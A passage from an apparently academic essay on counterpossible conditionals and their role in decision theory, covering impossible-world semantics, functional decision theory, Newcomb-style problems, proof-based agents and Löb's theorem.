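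Kocurek also reports an argument from Sara Bernstein's work on causation by omission. Suppose there had been a prize for squaring the circle. Hobbes's failure to square it would be part of the reason nobody claimed the prize, but his failure to bribe the committee would not be if bribery had never occurred to him. On Bernstein's account, a failure to do something is a cause only if the person does it in some reasonably close world. The impossible world where Hobbes squares the circle must therefore be closer than the possible one where he bribes the committee. Philosophers who accept this account of causation will find the argument persuasive, but others can reject the account and keep the principle. Kocurek counts Nolan himself among those who reject it.

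The dispute matters to an agent asking what would happen if it took another action. If the antecedent is only that its body moves differently, a malfunction would make it true. Because the principle ranks possible worlds ahead of impossible ones, the agent would then be considering worlds where cosmic rays have struck its circuits. If the antecedent is that its code returns a different output on the same input, it is true in no possible world, and the principle doesn't help because it doesn't rank impossible worlds against each other.

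### How much of arithmetic changes with one sum?

Williamson's chain of sums relies on the rule that lowering one of the numbers being added by 1 lowers the total by 1. If we keep that rule, 7 + 5 = 13 leads in five steps to 7 + 0 = 8. To stop the chain, an impossible world has to break the rule somewhere. It could break it at the first step, so that 7 + 4 is still 11, 2 less than 7 + 5. Then 7 + 5 and, presumably, 7 + 6 are both 13. We would also have to decide whether 5 + 7 is 13, and how many pebbles someone would count after putting seven next to five.

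Looking inside the calculator leads to a different smallest change than thinking only about the number line. Suppose the calculator adds in binary, where 7 is 0111, 5 is 0101 and 12 is 1100. The number 13 is 1101, which differs from 12 only in the last digit. That digit comes from adding the last digits of 7 and 5, which are both 1. Normally the circuit writes 0 and carries 1. To get 13, it would have to write 1 and still carry 1. But the same part of the circuit handles the last digits of every sum, so the sum of any two odd numbers would be one too high, and 1 + 1 would be 3. Sums involving an even number would stay the same.

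Schoonen wrote in 2016 that nobody had proposed a definitive ordering of impossible worlds, and Kocurek's later survey lists several attempts "with varying success". Schoonen explores an ordering that Mark Jago designed to model what a person with limited powers of reasoning can rule out. It starts with a set of blatant impossibilities and some simple inference rules. A world's score is the smallest number of steps needed to derive a blatant impossibility from its sentences. Worlds with higher scores are less obviously impossible, and Schoonen considers treating them as closer to ours. Under this ordering, a world containing the denial of "if p then p" is very far away, because the denial leads almost immediately to "p and not p". A more complicated falsehood may need a longer derivation.

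Schoonen points out that the ordering covers only logical structure, and would not measure how blatantly impossible it is to square a circle. If applied to sums, the idea would oddly count a mistake about a larger sum as a smaller departure from reality. Using only the rule about lowering a number by 1, it takes five steps to get from 7 + 5 = 13 to 7 + 0 = 8, but fifty to get from 7 + 50 = 58 to the same place. The ordering also would not rank the two screens, because neither "the screen shows 12" nor "the screen shows 13" contradicts any sum.

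### Worlds that contain too much or too little

Bjerring proves that if a world violates classical logic and is complete, meaning that for every sentence it contains either that sentence or its negation, then it must contain a blatant contradiction. This is a problem because many philosophers have taken impossible worlds to be complete. The contradiction is either a sentence and its negation, "C and D" with the negation of C or of D, or both C and D with the negation of "C and D". A complete world without any of these would obey the classical rules for "not" and "and", and so would be consistent.

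Judging a counterlogical by a single closest world gives wrong results if that world must be complete. Take the claim that if intuitionistic logic were correct and "A and B" were true, A would be true. This claim should be true, so suppose that the closest world makes it true. If that world is complete and violates classical logic, it contains a contradiction, say C and not-C. Then it is also true that if intuitionistic logic were correct and "A and B" were true, C and not-C would both be true. That is wrong, because intuitionistic logic does not include the principle that every statement is either true or not true, but it rules out contradictions just as classical logic does.

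Suppose several worlds tie for closest, each with a different contradiction. This makes the bad conditional false, because no particular contradiction holds in all of them, but it also makes a good conditional false. We want to say that under intuitionistic logic C and not-C would never both be true, and in one of the tied worlds they are.

This argument may not apply to the calculator sentence. "7 + 5 = 13" conflicts with the rules of addition, not with the rules for "not" and "and", so a complete world can contain it without a blatant contradiction if enough of the rules of addition fail there. Bjerring allows that mathematical antecedents may not need logically impossible worlds. We still have to choose which rules of addition fail.

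Nolan permits incomplete worlds, in which some sentences and their negations are both missing. These avoid the contradictions, but Bjerring objects that they explain very little. If any set of sentences counts as a world, then for any two sentences some world contains the first without the second. One world has "7 + 5 = 13" and a screen showing 13, another has the same sum and a screen showing 40, and a third has the sum but no screen. Only closeness then separates true conditionals from false ones, so the worlds are unnecessary.

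It would help to have worlds between these extremes that support some reasoning without containing everything, but it is hard to say where the reasoning should stop. Schoonen describes a related problem that Jago and Bjerring have discussed, which is how to represent the beliefs of rational people who don't see all the consequences of what they believe. If we allow only worlds that contain all their own logical consequences, we portray people as knowing every logical truth. If we allow any set of sentences, we portray them as incapable of reasoning. Requiring only that each world contain the easy consequences of its sentences doesn't help, because those consequences have easy consequences too, which the world must also contain. For example, a world containing 7 + 5 = 13 would have to contain 7 + 4 = 12, and so on down to 7 + 0 = 8.

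Bjerring's solution sorts worlds by their logic. Each world contains everything that follows from its sentences in some particular logic, and if an antecedent supposes that a logic is correct, we consider the worlds of that logic. This gives the right verdicts about intuitionistic logic. For suppositions that respect no logic, Bjerring adds a logic with hardly any rules, in which nearly every set of sentences is again a world. "If 7 + 5 were 13" doesn't mention a logic, so the rule for choosing one doesn't apply, and Bjerring leaves the closeness of worlds largely to intuition and context.

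### Dividing up the impossible

*Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) divides worlds into three layers. The innermost layer contains worlds that are possible in the ordinary sense. The middle layer contains impossible worlds that still obey classical logic, such as those where gold has atomic number 50. The outermost layer contains "anti-logical" worlds, where a sentence and its negation can both be true, or A can be true while "A or B" is false.

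In Huang and Wen's system, a selection function picks out the worlds that matter for each antecedent. If the antecedent is true in some ordinary possible world, the function can pick only ordinary possible worlds. If the antecedent is impossible but logically consistent, the function can pick only worlds in the middle layer, because the antecedent has to be true in every world it picks. The function can pick anti-logical worlds only if the antecedent violates logic. Someone who supposes that gold has atomic number 50 can therefore still use classical logic. A theory with a single class of lawless impossible worlds would not guarantee this. They also prove that a program can determine which formulas of the system are logically valid.

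The basic version of the system allows the function to pick no worlds, which would make every conditional with that antecedent trivially true. The extended version, SCP1, requires it to pick at least one. That stops counterlogicals from being automatically true, but it doesn't make any particular one false. In the anti-logical layer, the person building the model decides directly which sentences are true. Huang and Wen put the squaring of the circle in that layer, where they say logical laws "completely collapse". Hobbes's success leaves the sick children uncured only if someone chooses worlds in which they stay ill.

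A false sum would presumably belong with the squared circle, and SCP1 would then permit models where the calculator would show 13, 12 or 40. But the formal language treats "7 + 5 = 13" as a single unanalysed sentence, so we could instead put it in the middle layer, where classical logic holds but arithmetic may not. We could then keep reasoning with "and" and "not", but the system would still not determine what the screen shows. Huang and Wen leave further division of the anti-logical layer to future work.

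### Changing the words instead of the world

The second approach explains counterlogicals by changes in what words mean, so it doesn't need impossible worlds. In 2006 astronomers redefined "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto, partly because they were finding many similar objects. Consider "If Pluto were a planet, dozens of other objects would be planets too." If this means that Pluto might have been massive enough to satisfy the new definition, it is false, since a heavier Pluto would not make other objects heavier. But if it means that the word "planet" might have applied to Pluto as it is, the sentence is true, since the word would then apply to the similar objects too. Kocurek and Jerzak argue that nontrivial counterlogicals work in the second way, by changing the meanings of words such as "not", "and" and "or".

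Their formal theory evaluates each sentence at a pair of a possible world and an interpretation. The interpretation assigns to each simple sentence the set of worlds where it is true, and to each logical word an operation on such sets. On the classical interpretation, "not" takes a set of worlds to all the worlds outside it, and "and" takes two sets to the worlds they share. A counterfactual is true at a pair if its second half is true at all the closest pairs where its first half is true. Those pairs may differ from the original in world, interpretation or both.

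For example, suppose there are only two worlds, a rainy Wednesday and a dry Wednesday. "It is raining" is true only in the first. Classically, "it is not raining" is true only in the second, so the two are never true together. Suppose we now reinterpret "not" so that "it is not raining" is true in both worlds. The rainy Wednesday is still an ordinary world, but under a strange description. "It is raining and it is not raining" is now true there, while "it is Tuesday" is still false. This matches the judgement Berto and colleagues used against Williamson, that rain and no rain together would not make it Tuesday.

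The obvious complaint, which the philosopher W. V. Quine made against people who propose rival logics, is that this changes the subject. He imagined a city whose inhabitants say "and" where we say "or", and "or" where we say "and". They use the words differently, and it would be silly to credit them with an exotic logic in which "A and B" does not imply A. Quine thought that anyone who denies that every statement is either true or not true is likewise using words differently. We describe imaginary situations in our own language, too. If people had used "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" for two different planets, Hesperus would still have been Phosphorus. So if we hold the meaning of "not" fixed, nothing could make it both rain and not rain, and a conditional that supposes otherwise is trivially true.

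Kocurek and Jerzak agree that counterlogicals are trivially true when the meanings of the words stay fixed, but deny that counterlogicals that change the meanings are pointless. People who argued about Pluto agreed about its orbit and disagreed about what to count as a planet, yet they were not talking past each other. Kocurek and Jerzak think that disputes about logic are similar, and concern which rules to adopt for "not" and "or". A counterlogical shows the effects of adopting different rules by using the words in a new way. It doesn't talk about the words themselves, just as the sentence about Pluto mentions only planets.

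This is a good account of arguments between logicians, but it fits the calculator less well. Kocurek and Jerzak say only that "maybe" mathematical antecedents also involve a change of meaning, though they hope their view will extend to all counterpossibles. Suppose "+" meant "add, and then add one more". Then "7 + 5 = 13" would be true, but the calculator's circuits would be the same, so the screen would still show 12. For it to show 13, the world would have to change too, perhaps because people who used "+" in the new sense had built their calculators to match. The theory allows meaning and the world to change together, and needs this to explain why it sounds true that astronomers would struggle to keep up with all the planets if Pluto were one. But the calculator would then have different circuits, which is like editing the program x + 2 to read x + 7 and so learning about a different function.

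Decision theorists intend to keep the meanings of their words fixed. They ask about this code, this input and the ordinary numbers 3 and 10. If Kocurek and Jerzak's view covers arithmetic, decision theorists are asking the trivial question. An agent in Newcomb's problem wants to know whether box B would contain the million if the agent's code had returned "one box", and changing what those words mean would not affect what is in the box.

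### Any verdict fits some model

Kocurek and Jerzak prove that the same inferences are valid on both approaches in the basic language, which contains the usual logical words, "necessarily", "possibly" and the counterfactual. This is because for every point in a model of one kind, there is a point in some model of the other kind where the same sentences of that language are true. The approaches still differ in how sentences get their truth values. In an impossible world, "not A" can be true or false whether or not A is true there, whereas under an interpretation, the truth value of "not A" is always determined by the set of worlds where A is true.

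The logic that the approaches share is extremely weak. Kocurek and Jerzak show that for any list of counterfactuals, each approach has a model in which exactly those counterfactuals are true at a given classical point. So without further constraints on closeness, no valid inference depends on what "if it had been" means. We can't even infer "if A were so, B would be so" from "if A were so, B and C would be so." Some philosophers welcome this. Kocurek gives an example in which nobody can validly infer "B" from "B and C". If that rule had failed, both Priya and Quinn would have been sad. But to infer from this that Priya would have been sad, we have to use the rule that we supposed had failed.

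This freedom is a serious drawback for programs. Suppose a second copy of f runs on another machine, and its result decides a second customer's bill. We can describe an impossible world where f(3) is 10 on both machines, and another where the first returns 10 but the second still returns 5. We can also reinterpret the words to fit either description. So both theories let us say either that one bill would have doubled or that both would have. To choose between these answers, we need to know which results depend on which. Graph-based accounts are meant to supply this information by drawing the function as a single node with an arrow to each machine that runs it.

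## Can an agent intervene on the output of its own program?

In an ordinary causal graph, the two machines that run f on the input 3 have separate nodes for their results. Setting one node to 10 leaves the other at 5, so only one bill doubles. But we can add a node for the value of f(3), with an arrow to each machine's result. Setting that node to 10 doubles both bills, but only because we drew both arrows. If we had drawn only one, the second customer would have paid the usual amount.

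Functional decision theory (FDT) applies this method to choices. An FDT agent treats its decision procedure as a mathematical function, adds a node for the function's output to its model of the world, and chooses the output that would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend FDT partly because its followers take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem, a combination that neither evidential nor causal decision theory gives.

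### Depending on the same computation

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the two machines "subjunctive dependence". When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. The systems need no causal contact. Humans could build one calculator, and aliens who discovered arithmetic independently could build another on the far side of the universe. Someone who sees one calculator return 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can still infer what the other will return.

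Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator displays, she would have written something different if the display had been different. But a coincidence doesn't count as dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

A predictor can depend on an agent's procedure without running the agent's code, since an accurate mental model is enough. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another defence of FDT, extends this to a predictor who merely looks up the agent's future location in a reliable appointment book, because the entry would have been different if the agent's procedure had returned something else. It also describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye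 colour. This predictor is accurate, but a blue-eyed follower of FDT should still take both boxes, because the prediction would have been the same whatever the agent's procedure returned. To decide what to do, the agent therefore needs to know how the predictor makes her predictions as well as how often they are right.

### Newcomb's problem with an extra node

*Cheating Death in Damascus* defines the expected utility of an action a as

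U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(a, s).

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as box B being full, and u(a, s) is the value of what the agent gets by doing a in that state. Σₛ means that we add up the results for all the states. P is the agent's probabilities, G is its graph, and FDT(P, G) is the node for what the agent's procedure returns given P and G. CDT uses the same formula with do(Act = a), so the theories differ only in which node the agent intervenes on.

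For Newcomb's problem, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Draw a node for the procedure's output, with one arrow to the act and another to the prediction. Draw an arrow from the prediction to box B, and arrows from the act and from box B to the payoff.
2. Set the output node to "one box". No arrows lead into it in this graph, so there are none to cut.
3. Follow the arrows outwards. The agent takes one box, and the prediction is "one box" with probability 0.99, so box B is full with probability 0.99.
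4. Calculate the expected payoff, then go back to step 2 and do the same for "both boxes".

The expected payoffs are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, the same figures that EDT reaches by conditioning.

An agent that reasons this way will be nearly certain that box B is full, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives it no reason to change its mind and take both boxes. To evaluate taking both, the agent has to set the output node to "both boxes", and the probability that box B is full then falls to 0.01. They also explain that the graph can contain a node for the procedure using it, because a program can contain a description of itself and the agent can have a node for its output before it knows the node's value.

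FDT and EDT disagree when no computation underlies a correlation. In XOR blackmail, named after "exclusive or", a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. He sends the letter only if either she has termites or she will pay, but not both. The letter explains all this. Once she has read it, paying would show that the house is free of termites, so a follower of EDT pays. In the FDT graph, an arrow leads from her output to the letter, but none leads to the termites. Being disposed to pay would change when she gets letters and cost her $1,000 each time, but it would not affect whether she has termites, so a follower of FDT refuses.

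### Where the counterlogical enters

Step 2 introduces the counterlogical. If the agent's procedure in fact returns "one box", then setting the node to "both boxes" is a supposition like f(3) = 10. The arrows out of the node represent what would follow from the supposition, and the agent must have them before it can begin the calculation.

Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with an operator called "true", which would take any logical sentence and adjust the agent's probabilities to a scenario in which that sentence holds. With it, one could calculate how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They say it is unclear how to define the operator, and use a graph instead. Pearl had explained how to learn a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody had explained how to learn a graph of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call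 this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. They say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of counterpossibles. *Cheating Death in Damascus* makes a similar admission, but maintains that the right dependencies are clear in all the cases it discusses.

Yudkowsky and Soares show that the agent can't avoid the impossibility by asking what would happen if it used a different function. Suppose the agent's actual procedure is d, and it considers using another function that takes one box. The predictor has modelled d, so swapping the function inside the agent leaves the prediction unchanged. For the prediction to change too, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicted d did so as if d behaved like the other function. It is then back to asking what would follow if d had a different output.

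They defend FDT by arguing that it needs only a few counterlogicals, mostly about how other people's predictions would change, and that humans handle these fairly well. That seems right for Newcomb's problem, where the problem description includes the fact that the predictor is modelling the agent. An agent that has to work out its situation from observation would not be given that fact.

### Recognising a copy

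Soares and Fallenstein consider how to draw such a graph for a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent that assigns a fixed probability p to the other program cooperating expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. If the graph has a single node for the shared algorithm, with arrows to both actions, the agent expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

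A physical description of two computers doesn't contain a node for the algorithm they share. Somebody has to distinguish the algorithm from the transistors that run it, and then recognise it in the other machine. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether this would still work if the other program were written in a different programming language, or if someone had disguised it.

No method could work in every case. Given any program, we can write a second one that runs the first and then cooperates. The second program behaves like "always cooperate" if and only if the first eventually stops, so a general test for whether two programs behave alike would solve the halting problem. An agent could make do with a test that recognises common cases, but it would also need to know what to test for. Consider three programs that, like f, return 5 when given 3:

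- one that returns x + 1 + 1;
- one that returns 2x − 1;
- one that returns 5 whatever its input.

If f(3) had been 10, it seems plausible that x + 1 + 1 would have returned 10 too, since it computes the same function as f. The same claim seems wrong for the program that ignores its input, and 2x − 1 agrees with f only when x is 3. If programs needed identical code to share a node, x + 1 + 1 would not share one with f, whereas all three programs would if they only had to agree with f on the present input. Requiring agreement on every input handles these examples well, but it would exclude predictors with a good but imperfect model of the agent, which FDT is meant to cover.

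Imperfect dependence is easy to represent once someone has described it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent who copies the agent's action 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. In their graph, the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness both have arrows to the opponent's action. The agent then expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 from cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. Without the arrow from the agent's algorithm, defecting would have an expected value 1 higher than cooperating. In this example we know where to draw the arrow because the opponent's rule mentions the agent. Soares and Fallenstein do not know how to treat algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it, or opponents who rely on a rough model of the agent.

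### How far does a change in arithmetic spread?

Philosophers of science have a related problem when a mathematical fact helps to explain a physical one. Some North American cicadas have a life cycle of 13 years and others one of 17. The philosopher Alan Baker's explanation is that prime numbers help cicadas avoid predators that also appear periodically. A 14-year cicada would overlap with predators on cycles of 1, 2, 7 and 14 years, but a 13-year cicada overlaps only with those on cycles of 1 and 13. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, propose to test such explanations by changing the mathematical fact and seeing what happens to the cicadas. They want the first of these conditionals to be true and the other two false:

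- If 13 had also had the factors 2 and 6, these cicadas would not have 13-year life cycles.
- If 12 had also had the factors 5 and 7, these cicadas would not have 13-year life cycles.
- If 13 had also had the factors 19 and 23, these cicadas would not have 13-year life cycles.

Their rule is to make the change while holding fixed as much of the rest of mathematics as possible without contradiction. To give 13 the factors 2 and 6, they replace multiplication with an operation that differs only in making 2 times 6 equal 13 instead of 12. They also hold fixed the mapping between numbers and years, so a period of 13 years now divides into six periods of two years. Cicadas with a 13-year cycle would then overlap with predators on two-year and six-year cycles, and would not have evolved. The second conditional is false because giving 12 new factors doesn't change the factors of 13, and the third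 is false because the ecological conditions rule out predators with cycles as long as 19 or 23 years. Baron and colleagues then represent such dependencies in a graph whose nodes are statements about numbers or cicadas.

The rule limits how far a change spreads, but it can leave several options. With the new multiplication, 2 × (2 × 3) is 13 while (2 × 2) × 3 is still 12, so the result now depends on how the numbers are grouped. Swapping 12 and 13 in every product would remove that dependence, but it would also make 12 prime, and a 12-year cycle might then suit the cicadas very well. When more than one option holds as much fixed as possible, Baron and colleagues choose the one that suits the interests of whoever is asking.

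The same choice arises for f(3) = 10. Changing the sum of 3 and 2 affects every machine that adds these numbers, including cash registers that have nothing to do with f. If we instead keep addition as it is and let f's output differ from what its code computes, we affect only the machines that run f.

We also have to choose which links between mathematics and the world to hold fixed. Numbers correspond to many physical quantities, and Baron and colleagues imagine a change to arithmetic that turns gravity's inverse square law into an inverse cube law, so that galaxies never form and there are no cicadas. They therefore keep only the link between numbers and the lengths of cicada life cycles. They don't try to justify this choice, because they assume that the first conditional is true and work out what must be held fixed to make it true. A decision theorist can't assume the answer this way.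 If an agent in Newcomb's problem keeps the link between its output and its body but breaks the link to the prediction, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one.

*Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* objects that Baron and colleagues' method changes the structure of the numbers, so the conditional is no longer about the natural numbers. Baron and colleagues anticipated a similar objection to supposing that 17 is not prime. They replied that 17 would still come between 16 and 18, and that we can stipulate that we are talking about 17, as we stipulate that a story about Nixon losing an election is about Nixon.

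### The hitchhiker who has reached town

In the problems so far, the agent has not observed anything that depends on its own output, but in one due to the philosopher Derek Parfit, it has. A driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and offers a ride into town, but only if the hitchhiker will pay on arrival. The driver cannot enforce this but is very good at detecting lies. Once in town, a follower of CDT would see nothing to gain by paying, and a follower of EDT would count losing the money as bad news. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves both in the desert.

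*Operationalizing FDT* (2026), a post by Hebbar, assigns a value of 1,000 to being rescued and a cost of 1 to paying, and assumes the driver is infallible. If the agent sets its output to "pay", it gets the ride and pays, for a total of 999. If it sets its output to "refuse", it gets no ride and the total is 0, so it should pay. But an agent that has reached town already knows that it got the ride. If it holds that fact fixed, paying is worth 999 and refusing is worth 1,000, so it refuses.

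This ambiguity does not arise with ordinary causal graphs. Everything downstream of an act (reachable by following arrows out of it) lies in the future, so the agent has not observed it. In a logical graph, the ride is downstream of the agent's output although it has already happened. To define a "logical do-operator", which sets a logical node by hand, Hebbar must therefore decide whether to cut the arrows into the node and whether to forget observed facts downstream of it. In each version, the agent then conditions on the node having a given value.

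| | Keep observed downstream facts | Forget observed downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the arrows into the node | Option 1: refuses to pay the driver | Option 2: pays the driver |
| Leave those arrows in place | Option 3, which is EDT: refuses to pay the driver | Option 4: pays the driver |

Only the choice between columns matters for the hitchhiker, but the choice between rows matters in a logical version of XOR blackmail. In this problem, an agent finds a proof that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money is not upstream of its death. An agent using option 4 keeps the correlation between the two, sees that it survives if it burns the money, and burns it. An agent using option 2 breaks the correlation and keeps its $10. Hebbar finds it unclear which option is better, but uses option 2 in a "best guess" version of FDT. Option 4 seems more likely to favour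 cooperation with distant agents whose choices merely correlate with one's own.

Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same verdict about the hitchhiker without an explicit forgetting step. They give the procedure a separate node for each possible observation. An agent that sees the town intervenes on the node for "what my procedure returns on seeing the town" and does not treat being in town as settled.

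Hebbar points out that FDT has trouble with observations in general, because it credits one decision with the actions of many copies. Suppose that a fair coin determines whether someone wakes once, on heads, or twice, on tails, with no memory of any other waking. Some philosophers hold that on waking, this person should consider tails twice as likely as heads, because tails involves two wakings. An agent that does so, and also credits its decision to bet with the winnings from both wakings, will accept odds of 4 to 1 on tails, because it has counted the extra waking twice. Hebbar's remedy is never to update on observations, which avoids the error but departs greatly from how people normally learn. Hebbar calls this need "very unfortunate".

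### Can probabilities supply the arrows?

Hebbar also asks where the graph comes from. Ordinary causal graphs record which facts are independent once we know certain others. For example, someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer. Hebbar suggests that the same patterns could define causation among logical facts, and offers three ways to look for them:

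- Use the agent's own model of the world. An agent with limited computing power has to act while uncertain about many logical facts, so its model should assign joint probabilities to them.
- Use a logical inductor as the model. This is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time so that no efficient bettor can exploit it without limit. One could consult its probabilities from before it knew a particular fact.
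- Compare arguments instead of probabilities. Two facts are dependent if their shortest proofs share structure, so that a proof of both is shorter than the two separate proofs together. Since people are often confident of things they can't prove, Hebbar would extend this to heuristic arguments.

Known facts are a problem for the proposals that use probabilities. If an agent is certain that f(3) = 5, then for any statement B, the probability that f(3) = 5 and B are both true equals the probability of B. That makes f(3) = 5 statistically independent of everything, including the bill, so the agent would draw no arrows from it. The agent has to forget the value while remembering how it relates to other facts, and Hebbar has no specific method for this. A logical inductor has earlier states, but there may be none in which it knew about the connection and was still uncertain about the value. For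 example, it might have worked out that 3 + 2 = 5 long before it learned that a second machine runs f.

Even when the agent is uncertain, several graphs can fit the same probabilities. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, and expects the prediction to match its choice with probability 0.99. An arrow from its output to the prediction fits these numbers, and so does the reverse arrow. In the first graph, intervening on the output favours taking one box. In the second, the intervention cuts the arrow and leaves the prediction unchanged, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.

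Hebbar recognises this problem, and replies that real graphs contain so many facts that we can usually work out the direction of the arrow from some other fact. For example, suppose the predictor is sometimes ill, always predicts "both boxes" when ill, and is ill independently of what the agent's procedure returns. This rules out an arrow from the prediction to the output, because her illness would then be related to the output. But it does not rule out a hidden common cause of the output and the prediction, which is how a causal decision theorist explains the predictor's success.

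Comparing proofs has the advantage of working for facts the agent already knows. But shared structure has no direction, so it doesn't show which of two facts depends on the other. A commenter on Hebbar's post adds that a proof of one fact can never make another harder to prove, so the measure cannot detect facts that count against each other. A false statement such as f(3) = 10 has no proof to compare unless arithmetic is inconsistent, though there might be heuristic arguments for it.

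In practice, Hebbar's version of FDT begins with an intuitive guess at the graph, which the agent revises if the probabilities do not fit. Hebbar says a proper formalisation would eliminate the guess. Until then, FDT's verdict in a new case depends on the judgement of whoever draws the first graph.

### Everyone who runs the procedure

A correct graph would not end the dispute. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why he recommended major revisions when refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. One reason is that the supposition covers too many people. If the agent supposes that FDT returns "both boxes" in this problem, the agent must also suppose that every follower of FDT who ever faced it took both.

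His example is a man deciding whether to have children. He is sure that children would make his life miserable, but he values existing, even miserably. He also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had returned "no children", the man would quite possibly not exist, so FDT recommends having them. He ends up with a much worse life than a follower of CDT would have.

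This case is structured like Parfit's hitchhiker. The man's existence depends on the procedure's output, as the hitchhiker's ride does, and both agents have to ignore something they can plainly see. Someone who wants to pay the driver but remain childless could deny that father and son ran the same computation, perhaps because they had different information. But that requires a standard for how similar two computations must be to count as the same, which FDT does not yet have.

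Schwarz also asks whether supposing a different output of FDT in one problem changes its outputs in other problems. If so, FDT may recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another. Separate nodes for separate inputs would prevent this, but Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes want the connection. They describe an agent who would value getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping each gym session at $1,000. A follower of FDT goes today because next week's decision is so similar that skipping today means skipping then too. The two decisions have different inputs, if only because the date has changed, so an arrow or shared node has to connect them.

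Another objection is that FDT sometimes evaluates an act by what happens in scenarios where nobody performs it. If the hitchhiker's procedure returned "refuse", the driver would leave, and the hitchhiker would never be in town to refuse. Schwarz concludes that the theory should be stated only in terms of what would happen if FDT returned a different output, not what would happen if the agent acted differently. This would make the theory clearer but the counterlogical harder to avoid. Schwarz knows of no good model for supposing something impossible, and doubts that an agent who did so would still have coherent probabilities.

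Rejecting the dependence between copies also has a drawback, as another of Hebbar's examples shows. Someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each time it can press a button. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two of the copies press, and loses $1 if exactly one does. A CDT agent that expects the other copies not to press will not press either, because it expects pressing to lose it $1. But identical copies of a deterministic agent in identical circumstances must all act the same way, so it is impossible for exactly one to press, and the agent misses out on $1,000 by not pressing.

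Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes one box. This is possible, since such agents can exist whether or not they follow FDT. Kocurek also offers a reading of FDT without counterpossibles. In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor would have recognised a one-boxing agent and filled the box. But if the agent has a twin in another room, we still have to say whether the twin would also have been a different kind of agent.

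Soares and Fallenstein's other attempt uses proof search instead of the graph. They treat the whole environment as a program that contains the agent, and search for proofs of what that program would return if the agent took a given action. Such a proof would account for every copy of the agent, whatever programming language it was written in.

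## Can the consequences of an untaken action be read off from proofs?

Newcomb's problem, including the predictor, fits into a short program:

```
def world():
    box_b = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    if agent() == 1:
        return box_b
    else:
        return box_b + 1000
```

Here agent() returns 1 to take only box B and 2 to take both boxes. The predictor runs the agent's code to decide whether to fill box B, the agent then runs the same code to choose, and world() returns the winnings. In *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev describes an agent for worlds like this. The agent has the source code of both programs and searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u". It then returns the action a for which it has proved the highest u. This approach is called proof-based decision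 theory.

Both proofs the agent needs here are easy. If we replace agent() with 1 throughout the program, the program returns 1,000,000, and if we replace it with 2, the program returns 1,000. So the agent takes one box. We didn't have to specify separately that the prediction depends on the agent's output, because the supposition that agent() = 2 applies wherever agent() appears.

*Troll Bridge*, a post by Demski, points out that this agent treats its actions as observations, much as EDT does. The agent adds "I take both boxes" to what it knows and works out what else must hold. This is closer to asking what follows "if it turns out that I take both boxes" than what would have followed "if I had taken both boxes".

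The conditionals it proves are also much weaker than counterfactuals. They are material conditionals, which are true whenever the if-part is false. Since the agent takes one box, "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000" and "if agent() = 2, then world() = 7" are both true. A commenter on Slepnev's post showed that an agent can choose badly even when its conditionals are true. Suppose that action 1 pays 1,000 and action 2 pays 5, but the agent believes that action 1 pays 1. It takes action 2 and gets 5. Its belief "if I take action 1, I get 1" is now true, because it didn't take action 1.

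Slepnev's agent relies only on conditionals it can prove, and it cannot prove from that world's code alone that action 1 yields 1. But a proof may also use the agent's code.

### Löb's theorem

The agent needs a formal system for its proofs, usually Peano arithmetic (PA). PA is about whole numbers, but it can also express claims about programs and proofs, because these are strings of symbols and we can encode any string as a number. "PA proves P", written □P, then means that a number with certain arithmetical properties exists.

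People who trust PA believe that whatever it proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that PA itself can establish this only for statements that it can prove anyway. If PA proves "if PA proves P, then P is true", then PA proves P. In symbols:

□(□P → P) → □P

For example, let P be "0 = 1". Since PA can refute 0 = 1, proving "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" would amount to proving that PA never proves 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. If PA could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

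The proof of Löb's theorem assumes that PA proves □P → P. It uses a self-referential sentence S that is equivalent to "if PA proves S, then P".

1. PA proves that if S has a proof, so does P. (A proof of S gives a proof of "if PA proves S, then P". PA can also check the proof of S and so prove that PA proves S. Together these give a proof of P.)
2. So PA proves that if S has a proof, P is true. (From line 1 and the assumption.)
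3. Line 2 is equivalent to S, so PA proves S.
4. PA can therefore also prove that S has a proof, and by line 2 it proves P.

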